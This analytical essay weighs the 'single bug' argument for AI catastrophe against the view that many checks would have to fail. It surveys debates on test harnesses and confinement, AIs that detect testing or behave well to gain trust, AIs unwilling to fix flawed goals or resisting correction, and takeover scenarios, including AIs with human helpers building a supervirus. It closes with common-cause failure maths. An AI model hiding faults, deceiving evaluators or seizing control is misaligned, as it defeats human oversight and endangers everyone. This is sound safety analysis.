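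Goertzel had doubted that anyone could turn an everyday notion like safety into a precise goal, and making proofs easier to produce does not solve that problem. Mathlib, for example, has no definition of "does not harm humanity". Another participant in the 2010 discussion made a similar point about cryptography, where "provable security" means security within a particular mathematical model of the attacker and the system, and added that nobody had ever proved an aeroplane or a space rocket safe. The historical point is fair, but it does not help much if the first serious AI accident would leave no chance to correct the mistake.

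Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design a system with it in mind. Nobody designs the numbers a neural network learns. *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar point, describing machine learning as poorly suited to formal verification.

Developers can still prove things about the ordinary code around a network. For example, a proof might have caught the sign error in GPT-2's training if somebody had thought to specify that a higher score should bring a higher reward. If proofs took little effort, they could remove many of the mistakes that programmers normally call bugs. They would not remove specification errors or the bad tendencies that a model picks up in training, so the premise holds mainly for faults that nobody could find by reading the code.

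### Faults that change the aim but not the ability

In one LessWrong discussion, a commenter said that an AI controlling a car, a plane or heavy machinery could be at least as dangerous as a drunk or malicious human operator. Someone replied that this danger came from an AI failing to function, whereas Yudkowsky worried about an AI that pursued unfriendly goals very competently. The single-bug argument depends on a fault that would produce an AI of the second kind. The GPT-2 accident suggests that such faults are possible, although that model could only write.

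An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site whose members often discuss AI risk, objected that the first AGI would have bugs in its abilities as well as its values. People sometimes expect an AI's good behaviour to break down in unfamiliar situations, and the essay predicted the same for its competence. For example, if a company builds an AI to design paperclips, nobody will debug its understanding of geopolitics, so its mistakes there could go uncorrected.

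The author thought an AI would need far more ability to defeat humanity than to escape and attack it. If so, many AIs would try and fail before one could succeed. People could study the failures and use other AIs against the next attempt.

One reader agreed that the first version would be a mess but said the argument was about the first version that works well enough to do anything. By then, the developers would have removed enough bugs to make it a threat. The reader also thought AI might progress quickly from being able to attack to being able to win. Programs for the board game Go went from beating some good players to clearly outplaying the best within months.

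The essay's author answered that Go was a poor guide, because a program can play itself at enormous speed and always find out who won. Self-driving cars had taken much longer than people expected because they have to cope with freak events on real roads. The author thought taking over the world would be more like driving, and that there is no training data for running a secret worldwide conspiracy.

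Another reader thought a capable AI would know its own weak points. It could avoid any plan that depended on them, or find an innocent reason to practise, and wait for years if necessary. The author doubted that any plan involving many unpredictable people could avoid steps the AI had never tried. An AI might also have less time to wait if it expected a rival AI to appear first.

The Fermat project gives some evidence on both sides. Anthropic reports that its agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after the researchers moved it to a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which. In the November run, the agents had no such platform. According to iXBT, they had ordinary programming tools and a shared database, in which the lead agent created five tables within ten minutes to assign and track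 the work. Weaknesses in long, complicated projects can evidently disappear fast. But the agents could use Lean to check whether each step was right, and an AI planning a takeover would have no such check. The essay's comparison with driving is still somewhat persuasive, although the general expectation of a buggy mess looks much weaker than it did.

A better reason to accept the premise is that developers correct errors in a model's abilities more reliably than errors in its aims. If a model cannot write working code or loses track of a task, customers complain and the company trains it to do better. A mistake in its aims may cause no trouble until the model has an opportunity to act on it. Years of ordinary debugging could therefore produce a very capable system that still has the mistake in its aims. This argument applies only to mistakes that do not show up in everyday use, because a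 model that pursued an obviously bad aim in every conversation would not stay on sale for long.

Even so, the premises do not yet establish that a finished system contains a dangerous fault. Some faults remain, and some possible faults are dangerous, but the ones that remain may all be harmless. Suppose a system has 1,000 residual faults, and each independently has a probability q of being the dangerous kind. The probability that at least one is dangerous is:

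1 − (1 − q)^1000

This comes to about 63% if q is one in a thousand and about 0.1% if q is one in a million. Nobody has measured q for a powerful AI, and probably nobody could without building one. Much of the disagreement about how likely a fatal bug is may come from different guesses about q.

### Testing the complete system

Goertzel's essay set off a long argument on LessWrong in the autumn of 2010 about whether testing could find a dangerous fault in time. One commenter said that a shipped application will definitely have bugs in whatever the company has not specifically tested, so a self-improving AGI would likely have bugs in the "not killing us all" parts. The commenter argued that because programmers cannot even predict what accounting software will do in situations they have not thought of, it is close to insane to expect them to write an AGI that must be bug-free from its first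 run.

A sceptic said nobody had assumed this. Developers might instead arrange a "controlled ascent", in which the machine becomes more capable in stages and people correct it along the way. The sceptic also thought it crazy to recommend writing such a program without testing it, and wondered how people with these views had missed the importance of unit tests, which check one component of a program at a time.

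Another programmer in the thread said that unit tests would be useful and probably safe, but that nobody should trust a program because of unit tests alone. The parts may each work and still fail together, so someone eventually has to run the whole program. With an AI that might rapidly improve itself, that run could cause the catastrophe. The programmer saw no alternative to proving the system safe before turning it on. The sceptic thought this strategy was hopeless, because while one team searched for a proof, another would finish a working machine.

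The sceptic's alternative was a test harness, meaning equipment and software that feed a program inputs and record what it does. For an AGI, the harness would also have to confine the system. People who doubted that any confinement would hold often cited the AI-box experiments, role-playing games in which one person pretends to be a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. In a later exchange, a defender of harnesses replied that nobody should let a superintelligence talk to a single human who has the power to release it. Many people and machines could guard it together, the defender said, and they could choose how strict to be.

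An opponent in that exchange objected that the harness has two conflicting jobs. It must keep the AI from affecting the outside world dangerously, but it must also let the AI do enough for testers to find out whether it is friendly. The harness's defender proposed restoring the AI to its factory settings between tests, because an AI that could not remember its actions would have trouble connecting them with their consequences. The defender conceded that building a prison for the AI was the harder part.

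Resetting the AI would stop it from learning across tests, but a clever system might work out from a single test that it was being watched. Researchers have already found models that behave differently when tested. Most importantly, the harness cannot show what the AI would do if it could really take control, because testers cannot give it that power to find out.

They might give it a convincing simulation instead. In another discussion, somebody objected that a simulated world can never quite match the real one, if only because the real one contains the simulation. A defender replied that the simulations would not have to match. They would test a general method for giving AIs good goals, and a method that worked across many different simulated worlds would probably work in the next one, just as a single network design has worked for encyclopaedia articles, Go and video. This is a reasonable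 hope for behaviour in general, but it is less convincing for an AI that treats one world differently because it has worked out that this one is real.

Companies now routinely run and test complete AI models, so the 2010 fear that any full test might end the world does not apply to present systems. The premise has to be about systems above some level of ability, and its defenders cannot say where that level is. That makes the premise harder to test, but it also means a company could pass the level without noticing.

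### Whether an AI would repair its own goals

A controlled ascent would be much easier if the AI helped find its own mistakes. When the 2010 sceptic said that computers already detected and fixed bugs, someone replied that an AI with a bug in its goals would not want to fix it.

Suppose an AI manages a reservoir and should provide water for both towns and farms, but a fault makes it give no weight to the farms. The AI then reads its own code and discovers the fault. If it repairs itself, it will start sending water to the farms, and the towns will get less. The repair would make things worse by its current goal, which counts only the towns. So the AI may understand what its makers intended and still have no reason to do it.

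Another commenter asked how the developers could know that they and the machine meant the same thing by "bug". The commenter recalled a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's AI noticed that its creator wanted to reach the stars but had set a course to land on a planet. The AI treated the course as a mistake and changed it.

The strongest reply is that goals can refer to what people want. If the reservoir's manager had told the AI to carry out the manager's intentions and given it the rule about towns only as a guide, the AI would treat the missing farms as an error and report it. This kind of self-repair does not require a perfect system. One of the 2010 commenters accepted that an AGI could fix itself if its bugs were confined to the parts that would get fixed. But a fault may lie in the part that makes the AI care about its developers' intentions, and then the AI would have no reason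 to fix it.

The point at which an AI's goals become fixed also matters. One commenter described an AI whose early attempts to improve itself sometimes change its values by accident, but which later becomes skilled enough to keep its values the same forever. During the earlier period it might fail to protect a mistaken goal, which would give developers a chance to correct it. But an accidental change could also corrupt a good goal just before it became permanent.

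Developers who control the computers an AI runs on can retrain it to change its priorities, even if it objects. An AI's reluctance to repair itself is dangerous only if the AI can hide the fault or prevent people from correcting it. The premise that an AI would be reluctant therefore adds little to the argument without the claim that some errors are unrecoverable.

### Errors nobody can undo

The two sides stated their disagreement most clearly in their exchange about test harnesses. The defender of harnesses said that developers would obviously have to avoid permanent setbacks, but did not otherwise need to get everything right first time. The opponent asked whether they therefore agreed that there must be no unrecoverable errors, and the defender just thought far fewer errors were unrecoverable. The defender did not dispute this, and answered that developers would be able to practise in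 a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no lasting damage.

On this account, the two sides can agree that software always has bugs and that even one unrecoverable error would be too many. They disagree about how many kinds of error would be unrecoverable, which depends on how powerful the AI is when the error takes effect. For example, people can repair an AI that secretly has the wrong goal if they can switch it off, but not otherwise.

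Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, built much of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on this change, which they call the gap between before and after. Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist when people change its goals. After it, the AI would succeed if it tried. In their words, "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap", yet those ideas and theories have to work after it on the first try.

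Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem with launching space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, takes up the comparison in a review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers can only approximate the conditions a craft will meet until it enters the atmosphere of Mars, and Adler cites the Mars Polar Lander as a mission that seems to have crashed because of something its designers did not anticipate. A team that loses a probe can try again after a few years if somebody pays hundreds of millions of dollars, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second attempt after a failure with superintelligence.

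The comparison shows that good engineers can lose a machine they cannot reach, but some engineers succeed at the first attempt, as with the moon landing, an example Carlsmith (2024) gives in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. People manage such things by first working on lower-stakes problems that are similar enough to teach them what they need. The important claim is therefore that developers cannot learn enough about a powerful AI from weaker ones, and having only one chance does not establish that. Carlsmith points out that anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it contains no deadly poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely.

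Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the moon landing example by arguing that rocket engineers understood the physics, while AI developers have no comparable understanding. Adler adds that nuclear scientists know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction will grow out of control, but nobody knows at what point an AI becomes immensely dangerous. This seems right about the present state of AI. But the argument depends on ignorance, which people can reduce by studying weaker systems, including ones that try to seize control and fail.

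Another critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the phrase "first try", arguing that companies will probably make many attempts to give general AI systems good goals before any system becomes more powerful than the rest of humanity, and that each attempt will provide evidence about the next. The critic thought "last try" would be a better name if the phrase just means the system that disempowers everyone. The critic is right that developers will have experience by then. How much it helps depends on whether weaker systems fail for the same reasons a stronger one would, and a fault that stays harmless until the AI is powerful will not have caused any failures to learn from.

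Some researchers would rather focus on catching a bad system than on getting the first one right. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* compares this to using bumpers in a bowling lane. Even developers who cannot reliably give an AI good goals might reliably notice that its goals are bad and correct them. Adler considers a version in which the developers detect the problem and turn the AI off before it could plausibly escape. Detection and shutdown would then have to work on the first try that matters, so the developers would still need to get something right the first time. But Adler is torn about this objection and suspects that it should be possible to gain some robustness this way. That seems reasonable, because a fault in the AI's goals is enough for a catastrophe if there are no bumpers, but with bumpers in place they have to fail too.

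The last possibility is to prevent any single AI from gaining what Carlsmith calls a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it would succeed in killing or disempowering all humans if it tried. People could try to do this by spreading power widely and improving defences as fast as AI improves. If this worked, a fault confined to one system would not be enough for a successful takeover, however badly it distorted that system's goals.

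This may be hard to keep up, because people might need powerful AIs to restrain one another, and those AIs could take over together if they were able to cooperate. They might also seize power separately at about the same time, for example during a war that made everyone vulnerable. Carlsmith thinks some group of AIs will likely be able to take over together eventually if development continues unabated. Such a takeover would require many AIs to go wrong, but if they were all copies of the same model, one fault in its training could be present in every copy.

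The single-bug argument is strongest for an AI that already has a decisive strategic advantage. Whether people survive then depends entirely on what the AI chooses to do, and no reviewer, alarm or off switch can make up for a fault in its goals. People could still be blamed for deciding to build such a machine, as they could for building a boiler without a relief valve.

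## The argument that a whole project would have to fail

People who reject the single-bug argument say that only a large project with many trained people could build an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The people building it would have strong reasons to avoid a disaster that might ruin or kill them too. They would build the system in steps and fix the problems that appeared at each step, while it was still weak enough to correct. A fault could then lead to catastrophe only if many people and procedures failed together, which is improbable.

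The writers who have made the argument rely on different premises, so an objection to one of them often leaves the others untouched.

### Pinker on engineering practice

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) that engineers develop AI like any other technology. He says they build it incrementally, design it to satisfy several conditions at once, test it before anyone uses it, and keep adjusting it to make it work better and more safely.

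Pinker considers a story in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town because nobody told it to care about the people there. He thinks such stories refute themselves. Humans would have to be clever enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to "give it control of the universe without testing how it works". The machine would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains but still make elementary mistakes about what people wanted.

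The argument that people would have to be foolish to let a catastrophe happen works well against a story in which somebody switches on an untested machine and immediately gives it control of everything. It is weaker when a company tests its system for years, finds nothing wrong, and gives it a little more control each year, because nobody there has to be foolish for that to happen.

Pinker's point about the machine's mistakes conflicts with an argument he makes earlier in the same essay. He separates intelligence from goals to explain why a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." If so, the machine at the dam, like the reservoir AI that had no reason to repair its own goal, could flood the town without misunderstanding anyone.

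Pinker adds that an AI that did want power would be "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people cooperated with it, since it would need processors, infrastructure and robots. If he is right, a catastrophe would also require people outside the project to fail. His essay describes the AI of 2019 as incapable of abstract or stepwise reasoning. AI can now reason well enough to turn the human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into one that a computer can check, but it may still need people's help to act.

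### Loosemore on designers who have done their best

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore wrote a paper about scenarios in which people give an AI goals that seem good for humanity and it pursues them disastrously. In an online discussion of the paper, he pointed out that these scenarios assume competent designers, because they are supposed to show what could happen even if the designers had done their best. If some obvious change to the design would prevent the disaster, we have to assume that they have already made it. He thought it would be a bait and switch to answer a proposed fix by saying that the programmers might not use it.

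Another participant doubted that this was a useful way to study safety. They argued that someone who wants to know why aeroplanes crash should look for principles and write down best practices and tests, rather than assume that engineers have made every obvious improvement. A third participant answered that the assumption is right for anyone trying to warn engineers about problems they have missed, because engineers already know about the obvious ones.

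Loosemore's rule is fair in a debate about whether a safe design is possible. It does not help predict what a company will do, because the company may skip obvious precautions.

Some precautions are also obvious only in hindsight. One critic accepted that designers could probably guard against any particular disaster described to them, but expected there to be too many kinds of failure to think of in advance. Loosemore replied that, instead of relying on a separate fix for each one, his AI would judge every plan against a huge number of "weak constraints", considerations that each count for or against a plan but don't decide the matter alone. He argued that a person looking at a scene combines a thousand clues into one interpretation and quickly notices any clue that strongly conflicts with the rest. For such an AI to badly misjudge a plan, most of the relevant constraints, probably thousands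 of them, would have to fail independently at the same time.

Loosemore was applying the argument about projects to the inside of a machine. His critic answered that the constraints might all work properly and still be outweighed by other considerations, as happens when very intelligent people support forced sterilisation. The critic also doubted that the question of what humanity wants has a correct answer, as the question of what is in a picture does.

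The GPT-2 accident suggests a further problem, which is that the constraints a machine learns may not fail independently. People had judged many pieces of text separately, and one coding error reversed all those judgements. If a machine learns thousands of constraints through the same training process, a mistake in that process can affect all of them.

### Hanson on owners who test and monitor

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), an essay in Quillette, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson argues that AI makers and their customers have good reason to keep monitoring and testing AIs, because they suffer most of the harm when they get an AI's values wrong. He says they roughly choose the values that an AI's actions reflect, see those values in its everyday behaviour, and test them by trying the AI in unusual situations. Hanson also expects the best AIs in each area to have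 many competitors of similar ability. He compares the worst failures to military coups, or to managers who steal from a firm's owners.

Hanson put the chance that one AI would improve itself explosively and destroy everyone else at much less than 1%. For that to happen, one project would have to find a sudden, very large improvement that worked across a wide range of tasks, and keep it secret. The AI would also have to become an agent with goals of its own, and those goals would have to change radically as it grew. Its owners would have to miss the change, even though they were heavily testing and monitoring the AI as a very profitable product.

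Hanson challenged his critics to explain why an AI's owners would not notice that something was going wrong. He said superintelligence could not be the explanation, because the AI would not be superintelligent yet. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a LessWrong post, replies that the owners could miss it without the AI being superintelligent, because developers do not know what their models can do before or during training, or for a while afterwards. The post also criticizes developers for not testing models robustly before deployment. Companies now do more safety testing than that criticism implies, but they still find out what a model can do mainly by training it first.

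Another reader doubted that ordinary software testing was good enough for Hanson's purposes. Heartbleed, a fault in the encryption library used by most of the internet, went unnoticed for about two years. Log4Shell, a fault in common logging software, lasted about seven years, through 14 versions. Nobody found them sooner, even though banks, shops and governments had good reasons to want them gone.

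Owners also bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could spend $2 billion on a precaution to lower the chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand. That would save its owners an expected $1 billion, less than the precaution costs. If the catastrophe would cost the world $1,000 trillion, the same precaution would be worth an expected $1 trillion to the world. The figures leave out the owners' wish to stay alive, which is another reason for them to be careful. But people often accept a small risk of death for a large reward, and the owners would be accepting it for everyone else too.

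### Narayanan and Kapoor on normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more detailed version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal technology" to mean something like electricity or the internet, which can transform society but does so over decades and under human control.

They expect organisations to trust AI gradually, with a system having to perform reliably where less is at stake long before anyone lets it make important decisions. For example, a robot whose owner wants paperclips from the store as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. The owner would shut it down, and its makers would redesign it. Like the Effective Altruism Forum essay on buggy AIs, they contrast board games with self-driving cars, which took more than two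 decades because developers could safely expand their road tests only a little at a time.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also borrow checks from other kinds of engineering. Under the rule of "least privilege", a system gets only the access it needs for its job. A circuit breaker stops the system automatically if a measurement passes a safety limit, and a fail-safe puts it into a safe state if it malfunctions. Designers can make the system's actions reversible, and simpler AIs can supervise more capable but less reliable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because the person would probably start approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose to a less careful competitor.

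A system might behave well at every stage in order to gain power later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They are right that developers can look inside a model and that better AI makes deception easier to detect. But deception is a bigger problem for their argument than most faults, because they want organisations to trust a system with important decisions based on how it handled less important ones. If the system is behaving well only to earn that trust, a longer trial may just make people more confident in it.

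The confidence expressed in *AI as Normal Technology* also depends on a prediction that AI will not become much more capable than people who use AI to help them. The paper proposes two tests. If the prediction is right, AI should not do much better than trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that events have already falsified some of the predictions in these areas or soon will. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, disagrees with the view that people can rely on controlling AI without giving it good goals.

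Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument. They also accept that a company might be so powerful that its mistakes could "take down civilization with it", and they propose preventing such concentrations of power. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its makers' or users' intentions on a disastrous scale, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more measurements showed it was harmless. The example also gives a reason to take speculative risks seriously, since the astronomers had to keep measuring to find this out.

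By November 2026 the two were putting more weight on what happens outside the companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, which will limit the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility of AI that automates AI research, although expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in their first tests. They want many defences against AI risks, and giving AI good goals is only one of them. They argue that the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

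This argument differs from Pinker's and Hanson's. If society is resilient, a whole project can fail without causing a catastrophe, because power grids, laboratories and governments have defences of their own. But people still need to build the defence that Kapoor and colleagues describe. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that keeping control of AI required no drastic policies. The 2026 essay calls for "dramatic institutional change" to adapt to AI more generally. Resilience is therefore reassuring only to someone who expects those reforms to happen in time.

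Slow adoption may not help much either if an AI escapes. In their newsletter article *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The same would be true of an escaped AI.

### Which safety record to use

Pinker supports the argument by pointing out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He explains that people came to value human life more, so governments and engineers used accident statistics to introduce many regulations, devices and design changes.

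The improvement is real, but the figures start from a peak. The factories and railways of that time had engineers too, and became safer partly because people studied the accidents. According to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* in Issues in Science and Technology, the lessons from each air crash are one reason flying has become so much safer. Nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone.

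Death rates also show little about very rare disasters. Suppose small accidents with a certain machine used to kill 1,000 people a year and now kill 50, but the machine also has a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing five million. That risk adds 500 expected deaths a year, ten times as many as the small accidents now cause. Yet a hundred years of records would have a 99% chance of containing no such disaster.

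The record is also more or less reassuring depending on which technology we compare with AI. Bridges are the most reassuring comparison, because engineers can calculate the loads on a bridge before anyone crosses it, and they know how many earlier bridges fell down. If AI were like that, a catastrophe would take an extraordinary series of mistakes. But AI developers don't have that kind of knowledge, because they cannot calculate what a neural network will do in every situation.

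Early aviation is a closer comparison, because people flew machines they only partly understood. The sceptic of August 2010 used it as evidence that engineers are good at not killing people. Narayanan and Kapoor, also sceptics, list it with steamboats, mining and meatpacking among industries where companies competed at the expense of safety. The journalist Derek Thompson, describing their view, says it is normal for a technology to go through early "safety chaos" before regulation brings order. AI could therefore be a normal technology and still kill many people at first.

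The organisation the argument describes most resembles a space agency, with its trained staff, formal reviews and tests of every part. Two of the 135 Space Shuttle missions killed everyone on board, and each disaster required many people to miss or accept a danger. One disaster in about 68 missions may be a good record for something so difficult. But if the first AI able to take over the world had the same chance of failing, the low probability would be little comfort.

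As a product, AI is most like commercial software, which companies release with faults that they repair later. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* attributes several crashes between 2021 and 2023 to faulty software, including a driverless car hitting a sign and a robotaxi running into the back of a bus. If AI follows the same pattern, serious faults are almost certain, but people can usually repair them before anything terrible happens.

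Narayanan and Kapoor find the record of self-driving car companies encouraging. They report that Waymo has a strong safety culture and the best safety results, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, Uber had a notoriously lax culture and had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faces lawsuits. They conclude that being careful helped companies succeed. But by their own account, only one of these four large projects was clearly careful. Regulators and customers could punish the others because the crashes were local and left most people unharmed and able to complain.

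In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise people who put probabilities on AI catastrophe, because they think AI risk has no useful reference class, or group of similar past events to count. That should also make them cautious about how much the history of other technologies can prove. More recently, the Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), by two writers who have spent much of their careers examining environmental fears, defended such comparisons. They have found that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. Someone had earlier objected to this reasoning in a discussion of Hanson's views, arguing that whether a technology will be harmful depends mainly on facts about that technology, so it makes little sense to judge it by how often people have worried about other ones.

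Commercial software seems the best guide to how often present AI systems will go wrong, and early aviation seems the best guide to how much harm companies may do while they learn. We can't learn much from any of these comparisons about an AI able to take permanent control, because humanity survived all of these failures and could build the next bridge, aircraft, spacecraft or program differently.

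### Fear, competition and new problems

Pinker takes modern society's obsession with safety as a reason to worry less about AI. But engineers became so careful partly because people feared accidents and demanded rules to prevent them. If everyone trusted engineers to make AI safe, the engineers would be under less pressure to do so.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later and could use the resources for other things. This may be good advice about when to do the work, but somebody still has to do it before the system is finished. Hanson also thinks fear can do harm. He blames regulation inspired by fear of nuclear disaster for keeping nuclear power from reaching most of its potential for seventy years.

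Competition can make even frightened people less careful. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that steamboat and mining companies neglected safety because others bore the losses from accidents, and that this stopped when regulation made the companies pay. Making a company pay for a catastrophe is much harder, since nobody may be left to fine or sue it. A regulator would have to act before the catastrophe, possibly without a smaller accident to justify the rules.

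*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that when Anthropic sold shares to the public, it warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Companies often include unlikely problems in such warnings, so this one does not prove that Anthropic will deploy such models. But a company that always fixed the problems at one step before taking the next would not need to give this warning.

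The argument also assumes that only a large project could build a dangerous AI, which might stop being true. The reader who brought up Heartbleed said that only one or two people had maintained the encryption library that contained it, and thought a dangerous AI might similarly come from a small start-up or a foundation short of money. Training the most capable models now takes more computing power than such a team could afford. But a small team might discover a method that needs much less computing power, or obtain a large company's model without having that company's reviewers and security staff. The large companies would probably have better models by then and could use them for defence, so the danger is greatest if the small team develops a dangerous AI before they do.

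Skilled people can also fail when they face a new kind of problem. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* describes car safety research as mostly running a test and trusting a good result. It compares an AI to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while the sport was cracking down on drugs but later turned out to have had a sophisticated operation for hiding his drug use. Armstrong's testers may have been competent, but they were testing someone who knew about the tests and wanted to pass them, a problem engineers don't face when they test brakes.

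### If the whole project does fail

In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Kendiukhov accepts that a catastrophe from artificial superintelligence (ASI), or from the weaker systems that might come before it, would need many people to fail, and he expects that they will. He complains that most AI takeover stories focus on whether an extremely intelligent AI could defeat a reasonably competent civilisation. He thinks more people should consider whether a moderately intelligent AI could do catastrophic harm to a civilisation that responds badly to new threats.

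The AIs in Kendiukhov's scenarios are slightly better than humans at some important kinds of work. They can do original science but cannot rapidly improve themselves, and a competent society would catch them. In one scenario, the AIs and their human sympathisers work slowly on a supervirus, and the sympathisers document some of the research in public. Some people object but have no power to stop the work, and those who could stop it are busy, believe the concern is overblown, or are helping.

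Pinker expected an AI without human cooperation to be helpless. Kendiukhov thinks it would have no trouble finding cooperation, because some people would find the project exciting, profitable or ideologically attractive. The AI might not even have to deceive them.

Other scenarios are more ordinary. A company leaves out a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2%. Somebody leaks a laboratory's technical secrets to a group with no safety culture. An employee raises an alarm, and managers treat it as a personnel problem. Kendiukhov supports these possibilities with a list of embarrassing failures at AI companies, including the GPT-2 sign error. The list shows that such failures happen, though none of them came close to killing everyone. Because he selected only failures, the list cannot show how often companies get things right.

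One reader of the post thought incompetence might limit the damage. AI research depends on chip factories, reliable software and a working internet. If clumsy AIs filled the internet with computer viruses, scams and bad code, people might lose the ability to build better AIs long before anything could kill everyone. This is a good objection to the idea that incompetence alone would lead to extinction. It is less reassuring if the harm comes from something like a biological virus, which could keep spreading after the computers stopped working.

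Another reader thought that much of the disagreement about AI risk is about competence. Optimists describe methods that could make AI safe, and pessimists may agree that they could work but doubt that the people in charge will use them properly. This reader hoped for a near miss with severe damage, because it might make organisations much more careful. Kendiukhov shared the hope and thought that most futures in which humanity survives probably include something like it.

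The scenarios also give a reason to doubt that the whole project would be unlikely to fail. In one, a government official tells a company to turn off its safety filters because they are hurting the country's industry, or to stop its alignment tests because they are delaying a launch. A single order like this could remove all of those checks, even if hundreds of people had worked on them without making a mistake.

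## How much protection several checks give

People who think a whole project would have to fail are multiplying the chances that each check misses a dangerous fault. If one check misses a fault one time in ten, two checks might both miss it one time in a hundred, and five might all miss it one time in 100,000. People who worry about a single leftover error point out that a large system may contain many dangerous faults, and only one has to get through. How much protection the checks give depends mostly on whether they fail independently, meaning that when one check misses a fault, the others are no more likely than usual to miss it.

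### Five checks and a thousand faults

Suppose a company has five checks on an AI system: code review, automated tests, an outside evaluation, monitoring and an emergency shutdown. Each fails to stop a given dangerous fault one time in ten. If they fail independently, the probability that the fault gets past all five is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

If the system has 1,000 such faults, the probability that at least one gets past all five is:

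1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%

The one-in-ten miss rate has to be the rate for dangerous faults. A company that measured its checks on ordinary bugs might get a much better figure, because ordinary bugs are easier to notice. The formula also assumes that the 1,000 faults are independent of each other, but this matters far less than whether the checks are independent. However the faults are connected, the probability cannot exceed 1,000 × 0.00001, which is 1%.

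Now suppose there is a 1% chance of something that defeats all five checks together, such as pressure from managers to launch early. The probability that a single fault gets through becomes:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01001

This is just over 1%, about a thousand times what it was. For 1,000 faults, the probability becomes:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00995 ≈ 0.0199

That is about 2%, only twice the earlier figure. The common cause either affects the whole project or doesn't occur, and if it occurs, a fault will get through whether the project has one fault or a thousand.

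The result would be very different if the common cause applied to each fault separately. For example, 1% of dangerous faults might be of a kind that nobody at the company has thought of, so all five checks miss them. With 1,000 faults, the probability of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%. Anyone who gives a 1% chance that all the checks fail together therefore has to say whether it applies to the whole project or to each fault.

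Extra checks also help much less than they seem to. The table gives the probability that a single fault gets through.

| Number of checks | If they fail independently | With a 1% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.000% |

Adding more checks after the third barely reduces the risk, while halving the chance of the common cause would nearly halve it. Every check still has to fail before the fault gets through. People who say that a catastrophe would need many failures can therefore still be right, but they can't conclude from this that one is extremely unlikely.

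### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Engineers call this common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on it and date the first guideline to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. Analysts look for anything that several components share, such as a design, a maintenance crew or a room that might flood. For example, three pumps give little more protection than one if the same mechanic fitted all three wrongly.

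The simplest way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that one component fails, and let β be the fraction of its failures that come from a common cause. If a system has n identical components and works as long as one of them does, the probability that it fails is approximately:

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]^n

The first term is the chance of the common cause, and the second is the chance that all the components fail separately. The model assumes that the common cause makes every component in the group fail, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. This is often too pessimistic, and more elaborate models let a cause affect only some of the components. In the example with five checks, β is about 0.09, because each check fails 10.9% of the time and the common cause accounts for 1 percentage point of that.

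ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* gives an example of a system that fails only if both of its computer disks fail. Each disk has a failure rate of 0.017 a year, and β, the share of failures that come from a common cause, is 0.08. The common cause contributes 0.08 × 0.017, or about 0.0014, and separate failures contribute (0.92 × 0.017)², or about 0.0002, for a total of 0.0016. Ignoring the common cause would give 0.0003 and underestimate the risk by a factor of five, even though 92% of each disk's failures are independent of the other disk.

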